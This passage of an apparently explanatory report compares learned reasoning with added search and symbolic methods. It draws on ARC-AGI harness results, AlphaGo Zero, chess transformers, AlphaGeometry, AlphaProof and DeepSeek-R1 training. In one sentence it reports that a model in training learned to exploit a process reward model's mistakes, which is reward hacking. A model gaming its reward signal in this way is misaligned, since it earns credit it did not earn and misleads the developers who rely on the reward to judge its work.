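Case and Danger's AlexNot, self-published in 2026, takes the opposite approach and uses no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle. "Recolour the largest blue shape" compresses the examples better than a program that lists the colour of every cell, because it is equally accurate and much shorter. It is also more likely to work on the test grid. AlexNot searches by evolving a population of programs, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest which operations to try, a job that Chollet assigned to learned intuition.

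AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, and each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the third-best entry in the 2025 contest, which scored 12.6% on secret puzzles. AlexNot's designers could see the public puzzles, so the comparison may make it look better than it is.

AlexNot and NVARC's neural system together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, against the 24.03% that NVARC had scored alone the year before. If the two runs faced comparable puzzles, AlexNot solved a fair number that the neural system missed, at almost no extra cost. That is a good reason to build hybrids under a tight budget. But large reasoning models were scoring well above the combined system by then, so the result doesn't show that a network needs symbolic help to solve these puzzles.

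### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. A player sees a grid and a set of possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels add new rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% that month.

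The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy. An earlier preview was more lenient, counting actions only to break ties and allowing up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which describes a system that explores a game by building a graph of its states.

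A language model plays through a harness, the software that runs its tools, manages its memory and feeds it context. ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness simple, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) found that this had a large effect on scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

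OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the model's reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long, which is known as compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the claim that people can solve every game does not mean that each person can. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

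ARC Prize has since tested models both ways. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores and total costs, to the nearest thousand dollars, of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unpublished games, as given in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

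| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Strangely, in the Standard harness it scored half as much at low effort as it did with no effort. A model that does a little private reasoning and relies on it may perform worse when that reasoning is lost than a model that does none.

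The adapter's two features preserve conclusions that the model has already reached. They don't contain the rules of any game, generate candidate plans or check moves, so neither is symbolic machinery or search as this debate uses the terms. Much of Astra's trouble in the Standard harness therefore seems to come from limited memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the same explanation for people's trouble with deeply nested sentences. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. If so, the Standard harness removes something the model normally has, and the adapter restores it.

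The improvement since March came from both a much better model and a new harness. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effects of the new model and the new harness.

More recent scores in ARC Prize's table are also near the maximum, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table does not list the harness, and it evidently mixes Standard and adapter scores, because Sol's entry matches its Standard score and Astra's is close to its best adapter score. Strands Agents, a vendor of agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, against 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The claim is unverified, but if it is right, even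 some of the lower scores have more to do with memory than with an inability to learn new rules.

### Symbols that the model writes for itself

Astra developed a shorthand in its notes, although nobody gave it a symbolic language for the games. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

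Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world. The result does support him if his claim is that good reasoning uses symbols, but less so if he means that designers have to supply them, since the model learned to write these itself during training. He adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and that success on ARC-AGI may not carry over to open-ended real-world tasks.

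A third harness, PRO-LONG, gave Astra a code interpreter, but Astra wrote the search algorithms itself. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, a second to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. A similar approach won the benchmark's first milestone prize in June 2026. ARC Prize describes the winner as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python. Both are hybrid systems, and much closer to what Chollet proposed than a model that only writes notes. Astra's near-perfect scores with the adapter suggest that it did not need the interpreter to win these games, though it might need one for harder games.

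### Learning, hybrids or practice

Whether Chollet was right depends on what counts as program synthesis. He and his colleagues classify writing a chain of thought as search at test time, alongside the search for symbolic programs. By that standard, reasoning models confirm his view, since they solve puzzles that earlier language models failed by composing steps for each one. But his view then no longer implies that designers must add search or symbolic machinery, because the model learned to write those steps. If his 2024 argument meant that a network would need a separate program search, the ARC-AGI-2 scores since February 2026 count against it.

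The models may owe their scores to practice on similar puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach their scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that the reasoning of leading models depends on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and warns of new forms of contamination. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt represented colours as numbers and did not mention ARC or explain what the numbers meant. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still become very familiar with this type of puzzle.

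The results for smaller models suggest that such familiarity can be narrow. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. If these models had a general ability to infer unfamiliar rules, they would probably score higher on the games in ARC-AGI-3. But part of the difference may again come from the harness, and the games require exploration and memory that static puzzles do not.

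A model can practise heavily and still generalise compositionally. If it has met "largest shape" and "take the colour from the corner" in thousands of practice puzzles, and then solves a secret puzzle that combines them for the first time, it is recombining known parts, which is what compositional generalisation means here. Redhardt and colleagues' networks succeeded under similar conditions, with training that covered a great many combinations. Heavy practice does undermine Chollet's original purpose of measuring how efficiently a system learns, because a person needs far fewer puzzles.

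To separate the two, a tester would have to know which concepts and combinations were in the training data, and only the developers of the leading models could disclose that for their systems. The ARC-AGI-3 games partly made up for this missing information because their format was new. But ARC Prize published 25 of them in March 2026, more than five months before Astra appeared, which gave developers enough time to build thousands of similar games for practice. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any developer did so.

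## Game and mathematics systems with and without search

The ARC results do not show how much a commercial reasoning model's score depends on search, because outsiders cannot switch parts of the model on and off. Developers of board-game and mathematics programs can do this with their own systems, and several have published results for the same network with and without search.

### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo Zero

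AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a value for the position. The value ranges from about −1, when the player to move is sure to lose, to about +1, when that player is sure to win.

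To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value instead, and repeats three steps:

- Selection: starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
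- Evaluation: the network gives move probabilities and a value for this new position.
- Backup: the program includes the value in the running average for every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

The most promising move a in a position s is the one with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far, while U is higher for moves to which the network gave a high probability, and it shrinks as a move's own visit count rises.

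Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 25 visits to the moves from a position, so that the square root is 5:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The search tries C next, although the network gave it the lowest probability and B has the better average. If the position it reaches has a value of −0.45 for the player choosing the move, C's average falls to −0.15 and its visit count rises to 2. C's total is now only 0.02, so the search tries B next.

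In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move. The visit counts then became the network's new target. If A finished with 400 visits, B with 1,120 and C with 80, the targets would be 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and gradient descent would move the network's original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards them. It also moved the network's value for each position towards the final result of the game. The full training loss is

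(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²,

where z is the result, v the predicted value, πₐ the share of visits that move a received, pₐ the probability the network gave it, and λ‖θ‖² a small penalty on large weights. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets.

Silver and colleagues rated the finished program on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185. The bare network, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The bare network was still a strong player, rated just below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

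This comparison removed search only during play. The network had spent 40 days and 29 million games learning to imitate the search's choices, so its 3,055-point rating already reflects a good deal that search discovered. AlphaGo Zero also received the exact rules of Go, which the search used to work out the position each move would produce. Much of this knowledge of the rules is symbolic machinery as this report uses the term, while the network learned to judge positions.

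### How much search extra training can replace

Training and search both use computation, and Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other. He used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that can learn several games, to train about 200 networks to play Hex. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and he varied the size of the search at test time from 1 position to 512.

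On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for a given level of play by a factor of about fifteen. A program that needed 225 units of computation per move would need about 15 after ten times as much training, and about 1 after a hundred times as much. The reduction stops when the search covers only a single position, which leaves the network playing without search. Training is done once, while search runs at every move, so longer training makes sense for a system with many users, and longer search for a single hard problem.

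Over most of the range, a program with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Performance rose smoothly, without the jump that Jones had thought might occur if the network learned a key idea. He warned that this pattern might be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, two other simple games.

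These results weaken the case that a network will always need added search when it runs, at least in Hex. But all of Jones's networks trained on games played with a 64-position tree search, and the extra training compute went into more of this training, so the results don't show that networks can do without search entirely. Programs can also play Hex perfectly on small boards, so a network can reach the highest possible level of play there, which no chess program is known to have done in chess.

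### Chess without search at run time

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play chess without search when it plays. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, each taking up to a twentieth of a second, or about 8,900 days of computing for a single copy of Stockfish. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and it plays by rating each legal move and picking the best.

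The 270-million-parameter network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level in fast games. It could not have done this by memorising positions, since almost every chess game soon reaches one that nobody has played. It also fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. In a tournament among programs, it finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters had added just 40 points, so enlarging it further would probably not have closed the gap. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the network still could not imitate the engine perfectly, and that doing so might require a better architecture or better training.

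The tournament also included two programs, each with and without search. The search ran 400 simulations per move. When used alone, the value network picks the move that leads to the position it rates best.

| Program | Move probabilities alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search raised each program more than 400 points above its better bare network. But Leela's value network alone played nearly as well as AlphaZero with search, which fits Jones's finding that better training can partly replace search. A bare network may also do some look-ahead within its layers, as Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone.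 It too learned from games played with tree search.

Testing such a network on unfamiliar positions bears more directly on compositional generalisation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a chess transformer on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, and on Horde, in which one side has a large number of pawns instead of the usual set of pieces. The network lost 63% of its Chess960 games and 54% of its Horde games on Lichess, compared with 35% of very fast games of ordinary chess. Its Chess960 opponents were much stronger, with an average rating of 2,041 against 1,572 in ordinary chess, so the difference exaggerates the effect of the new starting positions. The network still won nearly a quarter of its Chess960 games, which it could not have done by relying on memorised openings.

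The strongest chess programs all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, and reports no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. These ratings come from a different pool of opponents, so they can't be compared with the ones above.

However, search cannot make up for every error in evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a transformer, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its own side as overwhelmingly ahead. It continued to do so for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Searching a few moves deeper doesn't reveal a fortress, because a fortress holds indefinitely, but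 Leela's network had apparently learned to recognise the pattern.

### Geometry and the choice of auxiliary points

In mathematics, the number of possible moves to search can be infinite. Someone proving a theorem in geometry may add any point, line or circle to the diagram, and the right addition often makes the rest of the proof routine. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This gives two triangles whose corresponding sides are equal, so their corresponding angles are equal too.

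*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a small language model. The engine applies rules of geometry and algebra until it proves the theorem or runs out of new statements. If it runs out, the language model suggests a new point and the engine runs again. The system uses beam search, exploring many sequences of suggestions in parallel and keeping the 512 most probable.

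The language model learned from theorems that the engine had generated. Trinh and colleagues drew nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises, had the engine deduce everything it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the premises its proof needed. Some proofs used points that the conclusion doesn't mention, and these points became examples of useful additions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, without using any human proofs. About 9 million of the theorems needed extra points.

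Their test set had 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students. GPT-4 solved none of them when it wrote whole proofs by itself. The engine did much better, and the number it solved depended on where the extra points came from:

| Source of the extra points | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules written by people | 18 |
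| AlphaGeometry's language model, with less than 2% of the search | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model, with the full search | 25 |

The trained model added 11 solved problems, and cutting the search by more than 98% lowered the total by only 4. At the time, this looked like strong evidence for combining a learned proposer with a symbolic engine. But later work on the same problems found that the symbolic side could have been stronger. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) revived an algebraic technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. A purely symbolic system that included this technique solved 21 problems, and adding the technique to AlphaGeometry raised its total to 27.

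Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced AlphaGeometry's language model with random guesses about which extra points to add. Their engine makes the same kinds of deduction as AlphaGeometry's but about twenty times faster, so it can test many more guesses. It solved 25 of the 30 problems this way. They also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which would put random guessing one problem ahead.

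HAGeo adds a simple rule for picking points. The program draws the diagram with actual coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. Such points are probably useful in a proof. HAGeo solved 28 problems on ordinary processors, without a neural network.

The 30 problems are fairly easy by Olympiad standards, as Duan and colleagues point out, and random guesses are less likely to succeed when a proof needs several unusual points. Their result still changes what AlphaGeometry is evidence for, because a faster engine also made the search efficient enough without a learned proposer.

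On a larger set of 50 problems, learning contributed more. AlphaGeometry 2, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), solved 42, while its improved engine solved only 16 by itself. The paper also tests the language models without tree search on 26 problems that need extra points:

- When the models gave only their single most probable suggestion, the system solved 2.
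- With 32 varied suggestions, it solved 9.
- With the full search, the system solved 26 more problems than the engine could alone.

The full search uses several language models and several search trees, which share any facts the engine proves. For a single tree, the best setting was a beam of 128 with 32 samples, and increasing either did not solve any more problems. Variety in the models' suggestions also mattered, because the search has no alternatives to try when a model keeps making the same suggestion.

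A further refinement is to have a second network judge which partial proofs look promising. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) reports that with this addition its system, TongGeometry, solved all 30 problems instead of 28. It also reports that AlphaGeometry's engine accounted for 72.5% of the problems AlphaGeometry solved from another set of 225.

### AlphaProof

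Algebra and number theory need a more general language than AlphaGeometry's, and AlphaProof uses Lean. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which transforms the statement still to be proved. Lean carries out each tactic and rejects invalid ones, so a finished proof is certain to be correct, provided the statement says what its author intended.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to this setting. The statement still to be proved replaces the board position, and tactics replace moves. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how promising the result is, and a tree search explores the possibilities. Unlike a chess move, a tactic can split a statement into several, such as the two parts of a proof by induction,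 and the search then has to prove all of them.

AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO shows how the network and Lean divide the work. The problem involves four positive numbers that add up to 1. The proof, which Hubert and colleagues print, has only two main steps. The first applies a known theorem about averages. The second calls an automatic procedure for inequalities and gives it some facts about the differences between the numbers. AlphaProof found the theorem and the facts, and the procedure did the algebra.

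Training AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave around 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because AlphaProof learns from any statement it can prove or disprove. It spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements. The search budget for a statement started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000.

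For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train at test time. It generates a large number of variants of the target problem, tries to prove them, and adjusts its weights on the proofs it finds before returning to the original. Some ARC entrants similarly trained on altered copies of each test puzzle, though on a much smaller scale. These are the shares of past Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips:

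| Computation per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The first two rows differ only in the amount of search. Searching 360 times as much added 23 percentage points in number theory but only 8 in algebra and 2 in combinatorics. The third row adds training on variants and also uses 100 times as much computation, so it doesn't show whether a longer search alone would have done as well. Combinatorics remained hard even with 360,000 times as much computation as in the first row, although Lean checks those proofs just as exactly. This is probably because the network rarely proposes the right idea, or because such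 problems are awkward to express in Lean.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem at the 2024 IMO, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together, they solved neither combinatorics problem and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

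### Proofs in ordinary prose

Google DeepMind had also tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language on the 2024 problems, but said only that it showed great promise. Such systems overtook the 2024 hybrid at the 2025 IMO, where an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in prose without using Lean, and kept to the students' time limits. One of the five problems they solved was in geometry, although general reasoning models had solved none of the 50 problems in a comparison by AlphaGeometry 2's designers early that year.

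The results are evidence against the view that Olympiad mathematics requires a proof assistant at run time. They are weaker evidence about whether it requires search. Google DeepMind described Deep Think as exploring several lines of thought in parallel and combining them, and neither company published a comparison with that kind of exploration removed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the score came from a single chain of thought.

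Proofs in prose also need people to check them. The contest's official coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers and then published them. This works for five proofs of a page or two, but it is much harder for hundreds of long, research-level proofs, because few people are qualified to check each one and a single false step can invalidate the result. Lean can check all of them, provided someone has confirmed that each formal statement matches the intended theorem.

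The company Harmonic announced that its formal system Aristotle, which searches for proofs in Lean, had done equally well on the 2025 problems, solving five of the six with every proof checked. In that contest, the choice between Lean and prose didn't change how many problems the systems solved, but it did determine how much work was left for human graders.

### AlphaEvolve as search over programs

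AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, searches for better programs instead of proofs. A user supplies a starting program and another that scores candidates. Gemini models suggest changes to the code, the scorer runs each new version, and a database keeps the best ones to include in later prompts. Jeremy Berman's ARC systems evolved their candidates in much the same way, but AlphaEvolve can work on one problem for much longer because its scorer measures progress precisely.

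AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, so applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can confirm this by expanding the formulas, so accepting the result does not require trusting the language model that wrote the program that found them.

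The AlphaEvolve paper also reports tests with parts of the system removed one at a time. Results got worse when the models always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and also when a smaller language model made all the suggestions. On these problems, both the search and the quality of the language models contributed to the results.

### When search adds most

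Search depends on both its proposer and its verifier, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and an exact verifier tests it. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of having found a right answer is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if the verifier also accepts 1% of wrong answers, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Only about 9% of the accepted answers will then be right, and making more attempts does not improve that share. With a better proposer that is right one time in ten, about 92% of the answers the same verifier accepts would be right.

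Lean and the geometry engines are close to the exact verifier in this example and test candidates with little compute, which is why search added so much to AlphaGeometry 2. Go and chess programs have exact rules but must estimate who is winning, and a bad estimate can mislead the search, as it did in the fortress game. AlphaProof had the opposite problem in combinatorics, where its verifier was exact but good proposals were rare.

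The longer each test takes, the better the proposer must be. Duan and colleagues could guess at random because their engine took less than two seconds on average to work through a problem, compared with 43 seconds for AlphaGeometry's engine on the same machine. If each test took a day in a laboratory, random guessing would take far too long, and a learned proposer would be much more useful. There is no exact test for a business plan or a philosophical essay. A system can still generate many versions and pick the one it rates highest, but its judgement limits how good the result can be.

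## Reasoning models and agents, and whether their search is learned or added

A network that proposes answers and a verifier that checks them can form a search system, as in AlphaProof. Developers make reasoning models by using the same pair to train a network and then removing the verifier.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model that came out of this, R1-Zero, went through about 10,400 rounds of training, each with four steps:

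- Pick 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic whose answers a program can check.
- Have the model write 16 chains of thought for each question, at first up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536.
- Check the final answers, by comparing them with the known result or by running tests on the code.
- Adjust the weights so that chains ending in a right answer become more likely and the others less likely.

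The size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the other 15 in its group. If r is its reward, its score is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, none stands out and the question teaches the model nothing. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, which this example leaves out.)

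Since the reward depends on the final answer, nobody has to judge the steps in between. Training therefore also makes a bad step more likely when its chain happens to end correctly.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought became much longer. The starting model mattered a good deal, as models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully in early trials because they repeated themselves as their answers got longer. R1, the version meant for users, went through further training stages, partly because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

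*DeepSeek-R1* also reports two failures with methods closer to AlphaGo Zero's. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was right, and the model in training learned to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, with a second network judging partial answers. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so the researchers limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The judging network was also difficult to train.

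DeepSeek's result shows that a strong reasoning model does not require tree search in training, but its researchers do not claim that tree search can't work. They report that it can improve answers after training if a good judging network already exists. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a later attempt to use tree search during training. It treats every 256 tokens as one move, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most about 64 moves deep.

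### Backtracking in a chain of thought

One example from R1-Zero's training asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares the equation twice and gets

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0,

which has no obvious solution. Some way further on it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returns to the original equation and starts again. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in such passages.

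This is learned search, since no designer wrote a rule for when to turn back. But a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's stores every position it has reached and can return to any of them exactly, whereas a chain of thought is one continuous text. The model can still read its abandoned attempts, but nothing makes it return to the most promising one or stops it from repeating one that failed. In the printed example, the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, just as the old one did.

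An advantage of learned search is that nobody has to define the possible moves or build a separate evaluator, and the model can vary how much it reasons. R1 used fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 for the hardest contest problems.

Added search still helped R1. On average, it answered 79.8% of AIME questions correctly, but it solved 90.0% of them at least once in 64 independent attempts. Taking the most common answer among the 64, which needs no verifier, raised its accuracy to 86.7%. The same voting method raised GPT-4o, which does not write long chains of thought, only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so learned backtracking helped far more than sampling and voting did.

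### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. Much of the argument relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. When k is large, only problems with a success rate per attempt of zero or very close to zero are likely to remain unsolved, so pass@k at a large k indicates which problems a model can solve at all.

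A model's average success rate over several problems can rise even when it stops solving some of them. Suppose that a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never, so its average rises from 10% to 45%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
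| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained versions were well ahead on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

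With so many attempts, the base model could reach some correct answers by luck. The researchers therefore read its reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics questions it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. Passing a full set of programming tests by luck is even less likely. They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, though on only two contest problems, and found that the base model would readily have given those answers. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) beat its base model at every k they tested.

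Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind does not produce fundamentally new reasoning, but they leave open whether much longer training would. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that its larger trained models kept a clear lead over their base models as k rose to 16 attempts. This may not contradict Yue and colleagues, because in many of their comparisons the base model overtook the trained one only after more than 16 attempts.

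The origin of backtracking is also uncertain. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web text used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have been exposed to long reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. To reduce this risk, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. This gain came without examples from reasoning models, but it was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

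For reliable composition, the distinction between new abilities and better odds of success matters less than it sounds. Sampling a base model 256 times helps only if something can pick out the right answer. Errors also compound over long tasks such as Tower of Hanoi, so better odds on each step can amount to a new ability to complete the task.

### Rewarding composition directly

Yue and colleagues' benchmarks do not separate known skills from new combinations of them, but a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues does. They took models that already knew individual functions and used reinforcement learning to reward them for working out f(g(x)). The models could then compose more functions than they had practised together. If this result holds generally, reinforcement learning can teach models how to compose skills they already have.

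*Composition-RL* (2026) tried something similar on ordinary mathematics problems. It joined two problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was much higher than after training on single problems:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
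| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
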